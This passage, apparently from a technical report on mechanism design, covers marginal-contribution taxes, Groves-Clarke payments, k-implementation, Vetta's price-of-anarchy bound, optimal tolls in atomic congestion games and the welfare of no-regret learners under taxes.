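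*Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games* (Rahn and Schäfer, 2013) studies games in which each agent's payoff is its difference reward, and proves that adding altruism leaves the smoothness bound on the price of anarchy unchanged. An agent that puts weight $\alpha$ on welfare and $1-\alpha$ on its own payoff maximises $W(a)-(1-\alpha)g_i(a_{-i})$. Since $g_i$ does not depend on the agent's own action, the agent ranks its actions in the same order for every $\alpha$. Making taxed agents care about one another therefore does not move them out of the equilibrium where both hunt hare.

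### Payments that do not balance

The baseline does affect who pays. When both agents hunt stag, nobody pays anything if the baseline is stag, but if it is hare, the planner pays each agent 4, which adds up to all the welfare the hunt produces.

No baseline makes the payments sum to zero in every outcome of the stag hunt. With two agents, the planner's payments add up to $W(a)-g_1(a_2)-g_2(a_1)$. If this were zero in every outcome, welfare would be a function of one agent's action plus a function of the other's. The welfare of mutual stag plus that of mutual hare would then equal the summed welfare of the two mixed outcomes, but the sums are 14 and 6. A bystander outside the game could pay or receive the difference.

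Refunding the tax revenue can undermine cooperation when there are few agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the beginning, suppose the collector splits all revenue equally between the two agents. A defector facing a cooperator pays 3 and gets 1.5 back, so it ends up with 3.5, more than the 3 it would get by cooperating. The cooperator receives 1.5 and would get only 1 if it defected too. So mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium, but it is an equilibrium for one agent to defect while the other cooperates. In a very large population an equal refund is harmless, because an agent's own tax has almost no effect on its share of the revenue.

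### Groves and Clarke payments

The planner needs to know every agent's reward function to compute the tax. A planner who wrote the reward functions knows them. If the agents belong to different owners, the planner may have to ask the owners, who may give false answers.

Suppose a factory would gain 5 from operating and its smoke would cost a laundry 3. Operating is best, since it yields a net gain of 2. If the planner sets the factory's tax equal to the harm the laundry reports, the laundry can report a harm of 10. The factory then shuts down, which saves the laundry 3 but costs the factory 5.

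Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves solved this problem in the early 1970s, building on William Vickrey's work on auctions. In their schemes, agents report how much they value each possible outcome, and a centre picks the outcome $o^*$ with the highest reported total. If $\hat v_j$ is agent $j$'s report, Clarke's payment for agent $i$ is

$$p_i=\max_o\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(o)-\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(o^*).$$

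*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) describes this as the loss that the agent's presence causes to the others' total surplus. Groves's more general scheme adds any amount that depends only on the other agents' reports. In either case, agent $i$ receives its true value for $o^*$, plus the others' reported values, minus a term that it cannot influence. This is the taxed reward, with reports in place of the other agents' rewards. If the agent reports truthfully, the centre's choice maximises the agent's payoff, so truth-telling is a dominant strategy.

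In the example, if everyone is truthful, the factory pays 3, and the laundry pays nothing and bears the smoke. If the laundry claims a harm of 10, the factory closes and the laundry pays 5 for having changed the decision, which is worse for it than the smoke. The factory's payment creates another budget problem. If the centre gave it to the laundry as compensation, the laundry could report a harm of 4.9 and receive 4.9, because the factory would stay open and pay that amount. To preserve truth-telling, the laundry's report must not affect how much of the money it receives.

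A centre of this kind also avoids the trap in the stag hunt, because it orders both agents to hunt stag if they report truthfully. But it has to find the best outcome itself and be able to enforce it, and the reports can be very large. Monderer and Tennenholtz note that in an auction of $m$ goods where bidders may value any combination, each bidder has to communicate $2^m$ numbers, which is over a million for 20 goods.

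Bad equilibria can exist even when agents have a dominant strategy. For a single item, Clarke's scheme is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 10 to one bidder and 1 to another. If the second bids 20 and the first bids 0, neither can gain by changing its bid alone, and the item goes to the bidder who values it less. Rahn and Schäfer exclude such cases by forbidding bids above a bidder's own valuation, arguing that overbidding is dominated.

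### When agents' contributions overlap

In some games, even the worst equilibrium achieves at least half the optimal welfare. Vetta (2002), in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*, proved this for games where each agent chooses a set of items, such as sites for facilities, and welfare $V$ depends only on the union of the chosen sets. $V$ must be nonnegative, must not fall when agents add items, and must be submodular, meaning that an item adds no more welfare to a set than to any of its subsets. For example, a second camera in a square adds less coverage than the first.

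Vetta's theorem also requires that each agent receive at least its marginal contribution, which is the welfare that would be lost if it withdrew, and that the rewards sum to no more than total welfare. Difference rewards with withdrawal as the baseline meet the first condition because they equal the marginal contributions by definition. They also meet the second. If the agents join one at a time, the amounts of welfare they add sum to at most the total, and by submodularity each agent's marginal contribution is no larger than the amount it added when it joined.

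Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, condenses the proof into a few inequalities. Let $a$ be an equilibrium and $a^*$ the optimum, and let $Z_i$ contain every item chosen in $a$ plus the items that agents 1 to $i$ choose in $a^*$. Then

$$W(a)\ge\sum_i u_i(a)\ge\sum_i u_i(a_i^*,a_{-i})\ge\sum_i\big[V(Z_i)-V(Z_{i-1})\big]\ge W(a^*)-W(a).$$

The first step is the condition on total rewards, and the next holds because no agent gains by switching. After a switch, an agent receives at least the welfare that its new items add to the other agents' choices. By submodularity, this is at least as much as the items would add to the larger set $Z_{i-1}$. The last sum telescopes to the welfare of all items in $a$ and $a^*$ combined, minus $W(a)$. The combined set is worth at least $W(a^*)$, so rearranging gives $W(a)\ge W(a^*)/2$, which means the price of anarchy is at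 most 2.

The proof is a smoothness argument, so the bound also applies to coarse correlated equilibria and to the average welfare of no-regret learners. The guarantee is weaker if adding items can lower welfare. For that case, Liu, Chong and Pezeshki (2016), in *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups*, state Vetta's result as half the optimum, subject to an additive term that depends on the welfare function.

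The optimal welfare can be almost twice the welfare at an equilibrium, as an example with two cameras shows. The first camera can watch site A, worth 1.01, or site B, worth 1. The second can watch site A or site C, worth 0.01. If the first watches A and the second watches C, welfare is 1.02. This is an equilibrium because the first camera would lose 0.01 of its difference reward by moving to B, and the second would lose its 0.01 by moving to A, which the first already watches. The optimum is for the first to watch B and the second to watch A, which gives welfare of 2.01. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* uses a similar two-agent game, with ties, to show that the factor of 2 is exact.

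That paper also proves that the bound is the same for every degree of altruism, including for agents that care only about total welfare and so have the same incentives as taxed agents. So if the untaxed rewards already meet Vetta's conditions, the tax adds an optimal equilibrium but does not improve the worst-case guarantee. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) verifies the conditions for a model of competition in generative AI and obtains a price of anarchy of 2.

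Several results vary the payments or the information. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) shows that if each agent receives only a fraction $\gamma$ of its marginal contribution, every equilibrium achieves at least $\gamma/(\gamma+1)$ of the optimum, so paying half the contribution gives a price of anarchy of at most 3. *The power of mediators* (2025) shows that games with exact marginal-contribution payoffs stay within Vetta's class when agents have private information, provided the conditions hold for each possible combination of that information. A designer with complete control of the rewards can also use something other than marginal contributions. Paccagnan's *Distributed control and game design* (2018) calculates the price of anarchy exactly for a class of resource-allocation problems and uses a linear program to find the rewards that minimise it. These rewards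 are chosen to improve the worst equilibrium, and the optimum may no longer be an equilibrium under them.

Vetta's theorem does not cover the stag hunt because it requires submodularity, which means that later contributions add no more to welfare than earlier ones. The hunters instead complement each other. Starting from mutual hare, the first switch to stag lowers welfare by 3 and the second raises it by 5. If the hunters could switch together, they would leave mutual hare, since both would gain. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* generalises this observation to games where welfare never falls as agents contribute more and each agent receives a fixed fraction of its marginal contribution. In these games, equilibria that no group would jointly leave are within a constant factor of the optimum, even where ordinary equilibria can be arbitrarily bad.

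### Promises that cost nothing if everyone complies

A planner who knows the optimum can remove the bad equilibrium without letting the agents coordinate. Monderer and Tennenholtz consider an outsider who can influence agents only by promising nonnegative payments that depend on the agents' actions, and who cannot tax agents, forbid actions or change the rules. The outsider assumes only that agents avoid dominated actions.

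In the stag hunt, suppose the outsider promises 3.01 to any agent that hunts stag alone. Hunting stag now earns 4 against a stag hunter and 3.01 against a hare hunter, while hunting hare earns 3 in both cases. The promise makes hunting stag dominant even without a tax, and the outsider pays nothing if both agents hunt stag.

Monderer and Tennenholtz call a scheme that costs the outsider at most $k$ a $k$-implementation. For a finite game in which every agent has at least two actions, they prove that the lowest cost of implementing a joint action $z$ is

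$$k(z)=\sum_i\max_{a_i}\big[r_i(a_i,z_{-i})-r_i(z)\big],$$

the sum of what each agent could gain by leaving $z$ alone. The cost is zero exactly when $z$ is a Nash equilibrium. In the untaxed Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gains 2 by leaving mutual cooperation, so implementing cooperation costs 4, compared with 6 for the Pigovian subsidy described earlier. With a marginal-contribution tax in place, every optimum is an equilibrium, so the additional promises are free in any finite game.

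These promises cost nothing only if the agents believe them. If an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the outsider will default, the promised 3.01 is worth about 2.98, and hare is again the better response to hare. With a larger promise, agents can doubt the outsider more and still choose stag. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's opening example, two agents choose between a fast and a slow service provider, and the outsider promises one agent 10 if both choose the fast one and the other agent 10 if both choose the slow one. Each agent then has a dominant choice, and because they choose different providers, the outsider owes nothing. But a larger promise costs the outsider more when it has to be paid, and learners that still experiment will sometimes trigger a payment. If each stag hunter independently tries hare in 5% of rounds, even the promise of 3.01 costs the outsider about 0.29 per round.

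The outsider also has to observe the actions. If it could see only that a hunter came home with nothing, a hunter could catch a hare, hide it and still collect the 3.01. Observation is harder when an agent is supposed to randomise, because the outsider cannot infer the probabilities from one action. Monderer and Tennenholtz suggest that a system administrator who runs programs submitted by users could check those probabilities in the code.

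Private information can make implementation impossible, however large the budget. In one example, an agent knows which of two games it is in but the outsider does not, and the desired action differs between the games. To secure the desired action in the first game, the payment for that action would have to exceed the payment for the alternative by at least 7. In the second game, the payment for that same action would have to be lower than the payment for the alternative by at least 1. The outsider sees the same actions in both games, so it can promise only one set of payments, which cannot meet both conditions.

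In the stag hunt, the tax could fund the promise. With stag as the baseline, a hare hunter who strands a stag hunter pays 4. If the stranded hunter receives that money, stag is dominant and the payments balance in every outcome. However, compensation is not a general remedy, because it weakens the victim's reason to avoid harm. A laundry that could prevent smoke damage of 3 by spending 1 on filters would not buy them if the factory always compensated it in full.

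Targeted promises also lack a major advantage of the marginal-contribution tax. The planner can compute that tax from the agents' current actions and one counterfactual for each agent. But to promise payments that single out the optimum, the planner must first find it, which can be hard because even 30 agents with two actions each have more than a billion joint actions.

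## Congestion games with finitely many agents: how good the best tax can be

With finitely many agents, a Pigovian tax makes the optimum an equilibrium, but there can still be worse equilibria. In congestion games, we can calculate how bad the worst equilibrium can be under a given tax, then look for the tax that minimizes this worst case. That tax is quite different from the Pigovian one.

### A toll that is worse than none

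In an atomic congestion game, let $\ell(k)$ be the cost to each user of a resource with $k$ users. The last user to arrive raises the cost to each of the other $k-1$ users by $\ell(k)-\ell(k-1)$, so the marginal-cost toll is $(k-1)[\ell(k)-\ell(k-1)]$. On a road whose delay equals its number of drivers, the toll is $k-1$, so a lone driver pays nothing and two drivers pay 1 each.

*Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* gives an example with two drivers on roads of this kind. They start in different places and have the same destination. Each can take a direct road there, or detour along two more roads to the other driver's starting point and then take that driver's direct road. The worst equilibrium has a social cost of 2 without tolls and 6 with them.

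If both drivers go direct, each needs 1 unit of time, which is optimal. If both make the detour, each has three roads to itself and needs 3. Without a toll, either driver would then switch back to its direct road, because it would need only 2 there even while sharing the road with the other driver. With the toll, switching back would mean a delay of 2 plus a toll of 1, for a total of 3, the same as on the detour. It is therefore an equilibrium for both drivers to make the detour, and the toll has raised the price of anarchy from 1 to 3. The toll equals the delay that a driver returning to its direct road would cause the other driver, but the other driver is on that road only because the toll keeps it off its own direct road.

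Both drivers in this equilibrium are indifferent between staying and switching. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, prove that if a game attains the highest price of anarchy possible under a given local toll, every agent is also indifferent between its action in the worst equilibrium and its action in the optimum. They define a stability margin as the total amount agents would lose by switching one at a time to their actions in the optimum, divided by the social cost. Their bound on the price of anarchy never rises as this margin grows.

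However, agents can strictly prefer to stay in equilibria that are almost as bad. If the delay on each of the connecting roads is $0.99k$ instead of $k$, the detour costs a driver 2.98 and going back would cost 3, so both stay. The social cost is then 2.98 times the optimum.

### More drivers on the same network

In very large populations, the same toll makes every equilibrium optimal. The two results are consistent because the population grows in a different way in each.

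Suppose that $n$ drivers start at each place instead of one, and that each driver adds $1/n$ as much to the delay, so that the total traffic stays the same. The toll shrinks in proportion. If drivers do not randomise, the worst equilibrium has one driver from each side on the detour, and the price of anarchy is $1+2/n^2$. This is 3 for one driver on each side, 1.5 for two and 1.02 for ten. On a fixed network, the toll approaches full optimality as the number of agents grows and each one's influence vanishes. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (Paccagnan and Gairing, 2021) cites a theorem on how fast finite games approach the large-population model. If costs rise strictly with load and each agent's influence shrinks like $1/n$, the distance between the two models' equilibria shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, multiplied by a constant that depends on the game and may be large.

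A worst-case price of anarchy covers all networks, including ones that grow with the population. Five hundred separate copies of the two-driver network have 1,000 drivers, and the price of anarchy under the toll is still 3. A planner relying on the large-population theorem therefore has to check how much one agent affects the resources it uses, as well as how many agents there are.

### A smoothness inequality for taxed games

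The smoothness inequality given at the start of the report relied on the agents' costs adding up to the social cost. Taxed costs do not, because the social cost leaves out tax payments, so the inequality has to keep track of both. Let $\hat c_i(a)$ be agent $i$'s taxed cost, $C(a)$ the untaxed social cost and $a^*$ the optimum. Suppose that for some $\rho>0$ and $\nu\ge 0$, every joint action $a$ satisfies

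$$C(a^*)-\rho\,C(a)+\nu\sum_i\big[\hat c_i(a)-\hat c_i(a_i^*,a_{-i})\big]\;\ge\;0.$$

Each bracket is the amount agent $i$ would gain by switching alone to its part of the optimum. At a Nash equilibrium no agent can gain this way, so the sum of the brackets is zero or negative. The first two terms must then add up to at least zero, which gives $C(a)\le C(a^*)/\rho$, so the price of anarchy is at most $1/\rho$.

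The multiplier $\nu$ rescales taxed costs so that they can be compared with social cost. Doubling all taxed costs would not change any agent's choice, and halving $\nu$ would restore the inequality.

As with the earlier inequality, the bound extends to coarse correlated equilibria, because the inequality holds on average over any distribution of joint actions, and at such an equilibrium no agent expects to gain by committing to the fixed action $a_i^*$. The bound therefore covers no-regret learners, provided they have no regret in terms of their taxed costs.

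Without taxes, the agents' costs add up to $C(a)$, and dividing by $\nu$ gives the earlier inequality with $\lambda=1/\nu$ and $\mu=1-\rho/\nu$. In *Learning in Games*, Foster, Li and colleagues (2016) quote the standard values for atomic games with affine costs, $\lambda=5/3$ and $\mu=1/3$. These correspond to $\nu=3/5$ and $\rho=2/5$, so the untaxed price of anarchy is at most 2.5.

### A linear program that finds the best toll

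The inequality has to hold in each of the infinitely many games in a given class. Because the social cost and the gains from switching are both sums over resources, it is enough to check one resource at a time. Suppose $x$ agents use a resource both now and in the optimum, $y$ agents use it only now, and $z$ agents use it only in the optimum. Let $\hat\ell(k)$ be the resource's taxed cost with $k$ users, which is $\ell(k)$ plus the toll.

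The current load is $x+y$ and the optimal load is $x+z$. Each of the $y$ agents would save $\hat\ell(x+y)$ by leaving. Each of the $z$ agents would pay $\hat\ell(x+y+1)$ if it joined alone. The $x$ agents would pay the same as before on this resource. The inequality therefore holds in every game if, for all possible values of $x$, $y$ and $z$,

$$(x+z)\,\ell(x+z)-\rho\,(x+y)\,\ell(x+y)+\nu\big[\,y\,\hat\ell(x+y)-z\,\hat\ell(x+y+1)\big]\ge 0.$$

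For a game with at most $n$ agents, this is a finite list of conditions. If the toll is given, $\rho$ and $\nu$ are the only unknowns and they enter linearly, so a linear program finds the largest $\rho$. In *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, Paccagnan, Chandan, Ferguson and Marden make the toll an unknown as well. Multiplying $\nu$ by an unknown $\hat\ell$ would make the conditions nonlinear, but since only the product matters, they treat it as a single unknown. The program is then

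$$\max_{\rho,\;\hat\ell(1),\dots,\hat\ell(n)}\rho\quad\text{subject to}\quad(x+z)\,\ell(x+z)-\rho\,(x+y)\,\ell(x+y)+y\,\hat\ell(x+y)-z\,\hat\ell(x+y+1)\ge 0,$$

with $\hat\ell(0)=\hat\ell(n+1)=0$. The best toll is $\hat\ell(k)-\ell(k)$. If it is negative for some $k$, the planner can multiply all taxed costs in the game by the same large enough number, which turns the subsidies into tolls and leaves every agent's choices as they were.

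The price of anarchy for the class is exactly $1/\rho$, because every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value. The dual's solution assigns a weight to each combination of $x$, $y$ and $z$, and a game with resources in these proportions has an equilibrium as bad as the bound allows. If a resource's cost is a sum of terms, such as $3k^2+2k$, the planner can solve one program for $k^2$ and one for $k$, then add 3 times the first toll to 2 times the second. The worse of the two terms determines the price of anarchy.

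### The program for two agents

For two agents and $\ell(k)=k$, the program is small enough to solve by hand. Only three of the conditions matter:

| $x,y,z$ | Condition |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | $1-\hat\ell(1)\ge 0$ |
| 0, 1, 1 | $1-\rho+\hat\ell(1)-\hat\ell(2)\ge 0$ |
| 1, 1, 0 | $1-4\rho+\hat\ell(2)\ge 0$ |

Adding them gives $3-5\rho\ge 0$, so $\rho$ is at most 3/5. The taxed costs $\hat\ell(1)=1$ and $\hat\ell(2)=1.4$ achieve this value and meet all the other conditions, so the best price of anarchy is 5/3. The same conditions give a price of anarchy of 2 without a toll and 3 with the marginal-cost toll.

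When two agents share a road, each has a delay of 2, but the best toll gives each a subsidy of 0.6, which lowers the taxed cost to 1.4. The marginal-cost toll instead raises each agent's cost of sharing from 2 to 3. In the detour example, the subsidy makes it attractive for a driver to return to its direct road, so the bad equilibrium disappears.

The subsidy does harm in other games. Suppose one driver has to take a certain road, and a second driver can take the same road or a private one with a delay of 1.5. Without a toll, the second driver compares a delay of 2 on the shared road with 1.5 on the private road and takes the private road. This is optimal, with a social cost of 2.5, and the marginal-cost toll leads to the same choice. The subsidy lowers the second driver's cost on the shared road to 1.4, so the second driver takes the shared road. This is the only equilibrium, and its social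 cost is 4, or 1.6 times the optimum. A planner who adopts the toll with the best worst-case guarantee therefore gives up the guarantee that the optimum is an equilibrium. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* leaves open how large this loss can be in general.

### Results for polynomial costs

The table shows the price of anarchy for costs that are polynomials with non-negative coefficients. A local toll may depend only on the cost function of its resource and, unless the toll is constant, on the current number of users. A global toll may depend on anything about the game.

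| Degree of cost | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best constant local toll | Best local toll | Global toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 2.012 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.33 | 5.101 | 5 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 | 18.36 | 15.551 | 15 |

The local figures come from *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*. The paper computes the best local tolls with a program for 100 agents, then separately proves that the values hold for any number of agents. All the bounds apply to coarse correlated equilibria as well as Nash equilibria.

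The marginal-cost toll has a worse price of anarchy than no toll at every degree in the table, but it improves the best equilibrium. For affine costs without a toll, even the best equilibrium can cost 1.577 times the optimum, according to figures cited in *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues, 2026). The marginal-cost toll lowers this ratio to 1 but raises the ratio for the worst equilibrium from 2.5 to 3. Which toll is preferable depends on whether the planner can steer the agents towards a good equilibrium.

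Constant tolls do almost as well as the best local tolls when delays have degree 1 or 2. The best constant toll is about $0.87a$ on a road with delay $ak$, and $3a$ on a road with delay $ak^2$. For linear delays, the best local toll is nearly constant when few agents use a road. In the version without subsidies, the toll per user on a road with delay $k$ is about 1.01 with one user, 1.02 with two, 1.06 with three and 1.19 with four.

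### Why local tolls cannot do better

Local tolls remain valid when someone adds a resource or an agent changes its destination. But they are equal on any two resources with the same cost function and number of users, which limits what they can achieve.

The solution to the two-agent program leads to an example with six resources, A to F, each with cost $k$. Each agent has two options:

| | Option in the bad equilibrium | Option in the optimum |
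|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | A, B, C | A, D, E |
| Agent 2 | A, B, D | B, C, F |

In the optimum, every resource has one user, each agent has a cost of 3 and the social cost is 6. In the bad equilibrium, the agents share A and B, so each has a cost of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 and the social cost is 10. If agent 1 switched alone, it would share A and D with agent 2 and have E to itself. It would still use two shared resources and one unshared one, so its taxed cost would be the same under any local toll. The same is true of agent 2, so no local toll can remove this equilibrium. Therefore, no local toll can guarantee two agents a price of anarchy below 10/6 = 5/3, the value that the program found.

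A global toll can remove the bad equilibrium. For example, a small subsidy on E and F makes each agent strictly prefer its optimal option whatever the other agent does. This subsidy is not local because it treats E and F differently from other resources with the same cost function.

The same obstacle explains the figure of 2.012 for larger numbers of agents. This is the known price of anarchy of untaxed games in which each agent picks one of several identical machines and a machine's cost equals its number of users. A local toll changes the cost of every machine in the same way, and Paccagnan and his co-authors note that for any non-negative local toll, some game of this type has a price of anarchy of at least 2.012.

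### Why no efficient method can guarantee more

Global tolls lower the price of anarchy only from 2.012 to 2 for affine costs. Paccagnan and Gairing prove that, in general congestion games, no method whose running time is polynomial in the size of the game can guarantee a better factor, even if it controls the agents directly.

Their result covers costs that never fall with load and for which the total cost $k\,\ell(k)$ is convex. If all resources have the same cost function $\ell$, it is NP-hard to find a joint action whose social cost is within any factor smaller than

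$$H_\ell=\sup_{x\in\{1,2,\dots\}}\frac{\mathbb E\big[P\,\ell(P)\big]}{x\,\ell(x)},\qquad P\sim\text{Poisson}(x),$$

of the minimum. An efficient method that did better would also solve a large family of problems for which most computer scientists believe no efficient method exists.

The denominator is the total cost of a resource with exactly $x$ users. The numerator is its average total cost when the number of users varies at random around $x$, as it does when many agents choose independently. The proof constructs two kinds of games. In one kind, the agents can coordinate so that every resource has exactly $x$ users, and in the other they can do hardly any better than if they chose at random. Telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard, and a method with a guarantee better than $H_\ell$ could do it.

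For linear cost $\ell(k)=k$, the numerator is the mean of $P^2$, which is $x^2+x$. The ratio is

$$\frac{x^2+x}{x^2}=1+\frac1x,$$

which is highest at $x=1$, so $H_\ell=2$. For $k^2$ and $k^3$ the highest ratio also occurs at $x=1$, and the factors are 5 and 15. These numbers, called Bell numbers, count the ways to divide two, three or four objects into groups, and they are the same as the figures for global tolls in the table.

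### A tax that matches the limit

In 2010, Ioannis Caragiannis, Christos Kaklamanis and Panagiotis Kanellopoulos designed taxes that achieve the factor of 2 for linear costs. In 2019, Vittorio Bilò and Cosimo Vinci designed taxes that achieve the Bell numbers for polynomial costs. Both groups conjectured that their taxes were optimal. Paccagnan and Gairing proved the conjectures and constructed matching taxes for all the costs that their hardness theorem covers.

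The planner first makes a plan that gives each agent a probability of choosing each of its options. Let $v_f$ be the resulting expected load on resource $f$. For linear costs, the planner chooses the probabilities that minimise $\sum_f(v_f^2+v_f)$. This problem is convex, so the planner can solve it efficiently to any desired precision. The toll on resource $f$ is then $v_f$, regardless of how many agents actually use it.

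The proof that the price of anarchy is at most 2 is short. Let $k_f$ be the loads at an equilibrium. Each user of $f$ pays $k_f+v_f$. No agent can gain by switching to a random option drawn according to the plan, where it would pay at most $k_f+1+v_f$ on each resource $f$. Summing over agents gives

$$\sum_f k_f(k_f+v_f)\;\le\;\sum_f v_f(k_f+1+v_f).$$

The terms $k_fv_f$ cancel, which leaves $\sum_f k_f^2\le\sum_f(v_f^2+v_f)$. The left-hand side is the social cost at the equilibrium, and the right-hand side is the quantity that the planner minimised. Let $k_f^*$ be the loads in the optimum. The optimum is also a possible plan, so the right-hand side is at most $\sum_f(k_f^{*2}+k_f^*)$. Since the $k_f^*$ are whole numbers, $k_f^*\le k_f^{*2}$, so this sum is at most twice the optimal social cost.

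The toll is Pigou's formula, load times slope, evaluated at the planned load. It resembles the fixed tolls for very large populations, except that the planner minimises $v_f^2+v_f$ instead of $v_f^2$. For other costs, the toll generally varies with the number of users. Paccagnan and Gairing choose taxed costs $\hat\ell(k)$ that satisfy

$$k\,\ell(k)-k\,\hat\ell(k)+v\,\hat\ell(k+1)=\mathbb E\big[P\,\ell(P)\big],\qquad P\sim\text{Poisson}(v),$$

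for every $k$, which produces the same cancellation.

The bound also holds for coarse correlated equilibria, since the plan is fixed before the agents act. A planner can therefore approximately minimize cost by simulating no-regret learners under the tax for polynomially many rounds and keeping the lowest-cost joint action they try. That action's cost is within a factor of $H_\ell$ of the minimum, up to an arbitrarily small error. No other efficiently computed tax can guarantee a factor below $H_\ell$ for all coarse correlated equilibria, because simulating learners under such a tax would beat the limit on efficient methods.

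### "Optimal" in the worst case

Paccagnan and Gairing call their tax optimal because no efficient method has a better guarantee over all games, but another tax can do better in a particular game. In the example with six resources, the best plan puts an expected load of 1 on every resource, so all six tolls are the same and the bad equilibrium remains. A small subsidy on E and F would remove it. The hardness theorem doesn't prevent a planner from finding the optimum in a game this small, because the planner can try all the options.

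The theorem also concerns congestion games in which the agents' options can be any sets of resources. The tax and its guarantee still apply to road networks, where the options are routes, but the hardness proof does not. Paccagnan and Gairing leave open whether the same limit applies to road networks.

The factors are close to 1 when one more user adds little to the cost of a resource. For affine costs $ak+b$, the ratio in the formula is $1+a/(ax+b)$, which equals $1+a/(a+b)$ at $x=1$. If a road takes 99 seconds when empty and each driver adds 1 second, the factor is 1.01.

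Traffic engineers model delays as $ak^4+b$, with $a$ much smaller than $b$. On real roads, congestion matters only when there are many vehicles, and random variation in their number is then small compared with the average. If it takes 1,000 vehicles to double the travel time on an empty road, the factor is about 1.006, compared with 52 (the fifth Bell number) if $b$ were 0. Paccagnan and Gairing also find factors close to 1 for standard test networks, including one based on Sioux Falls.

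### When the number of agents is uncertain

The global tax depends on a plan for a known set of agents. Christodoulou and colleagues study a planner who has only a prediction of demand, which may be wrong. Their planner raises the cost of resources directly, for example by slowing down a road. Unlike a toll, this increase counts towards the social cost.

For polynomial costs of degree $d$, the mechanism has a parameter $\beta$ between 1 and $d+1$, which is set higher when the prediction is trusted more. Some equilibrium has cost at most $(d+1)/\beta$ times the original optimum if the prediction is right, and at most $\beta(d+1)$ times the optimum however wrong it is. For linear costs and full confidence ($\beta = 2$), these factors are 1 and 4.

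Both guarantees concern the best equilibrium. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that a planner who wants *every* equilibrium to be optimal when the prediction is right must accept an unbounded loss when it is wrong. In very large populations, if a mechanism has even one optimal equilibrium under a correct prediction, an arbitrarily small error can return the price of anarchy to its level without intervention. The marginal-cost toll avoids this problem in such populations because it adjusts to the actual load.

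## What learning agents reach under a tax

A tax can give a game good equilibria without leading learning agents to any of them. What the agents reach depends on how they learn. The most general theorems assume only that each agent has little regret, and they bound average welfare over many rounds. Stronger conclusions require either more assumptions about the learners or extra payments.

### Average welfare over many rounds

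In the long run, smoothness bounds also apply to the average welfare of no-regret learners. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) credits this result to Avrim Blum and colleagues (2008) and to Roughgarden. But after finitely many rounds, learners still have some regret, so the bound needs an extra term.

For a taxed game, the term follows from the smoothness inequality with constants $\rho$ and $\nu$ in the previous section. Let $R_i(T)$ be agent $i$'s regret after $T$ rounds, measured in taxed costs. Averaging the inequality over the rounds gives

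$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}C(a^t)\;\le\;\frac1\rho\Big[C(a^*)+\frac{\nu}{T}\sum_iR_i(T)\Big].$$

For two agents on roads with linear delays, the best local toll has $\rho=3/5$ and $\nu=1$. If each agent's regret after $T$ rounds is $\sqrt T$, then the average social cost over 10,000 rounds is at most 5/3 times the optimum plus 0.03.

The marginal-cost toll gives a stronger result in very large populations. If total cost is convex, the social cost lies above its tangents, and with this toll the slopes of those tangents are the taxed costs $\hat c_f$. So in every round

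$$C(u^t)-C(u^*)\;\le\;\sum_f\big(u^t_f-u^*_f\big)\,\hat c_f(u^t_f).$$

The right-hand side is what the population would save if it switched to the optimal split while taxed costs stayed at their current levels. Averaged over all rounds, this saving is at most the average regret per agent and round. The average social cost therefore exceeds the optimum by no more than the average regret. Since no round can have a social cost below the optimum, rounds far above it must also be rare. With an average regret of 0.01, at most 10% of rounds can have a social cost 0.1 or more above the optimum.

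Foster and colleagues show that learners approach a smoothness bound faster if one accepts a slightly worse factor. They use the Hedge algorithm, which lowers the probability of an action exponentially as its past cost grows. In a $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth game with $n$ agents, $d$ actions per agent and costs between 0 and 1, Hedge with learning rate $\varepsilon$ keeps the expected average social cost below

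$$\frac{1}{1-\mu-\varepsilon}\Big[\lambda\,C(a^*)+\frac{n\ln d}{\varepsilon T}\Big].$$

The extra term now shrinks like $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$. For untaxed congestion games with affine costs and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the factor rises from 2.5 to 2.7. A similar bound holds with high probability. Foster and colleagues also cover agents that observe only the cost of the action they took, and populations in which some agents leave and others replace them. The proof assumes that the agents' costs add up to the social cost. It extends to a taxed game if the total taxed cost is at most a fixed multiple of the social cost, although the factor then rises a little further.

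Private circumstances can also change from round to round. Hartline and colleagues study repeated games in which one player is drawn at random from each of several populations every round, as when different advertisers meet in successive auctions. If all players have vanishing regret, average welfare almost surely meets the smoothness bound of the game with public information. Their measure of welfare includes the organiser's revenue, so payments cancel out, as tax payments do here.

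### What these bounds leave out

A bound on the average cost across rounds allows the last round to be much worse. This matters if a designer trains agents in simulation and then deploys their final policies. If the bound is twice the optimal cost, the learners could spend half of the rounds at the optimum and the other half, including the last, at three times the optimal cost.

Anagnostides and Sandholm show that play itself approaches Nash equilibria when a smoothness argument proves that equilibria are fully efficient and agents use *optimistic* mirror descent, which adjusts each step using a prediction of the next round's rewards. Ordinary mirror descent can fail to approach them under the same smoothness condition. The theorem defines efficiency by the sum of the payoffs that the agents maximise, so in a taxed game the condition must hold for the taxed payoffs.

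The bounds also don't cover agents whose regret does not vanish. An agent that never stops trying random actions in a fixed share of rounds usually has regret proportional to $T$, so its contribution to the extra term never disappears.

Agents with low regret can still reach the worse of two equilibria. In the taxed stag hunt, two agents that hunt hare in every round have no regret, because each would earn less by hunting stag alone.

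### Prices that follow current play

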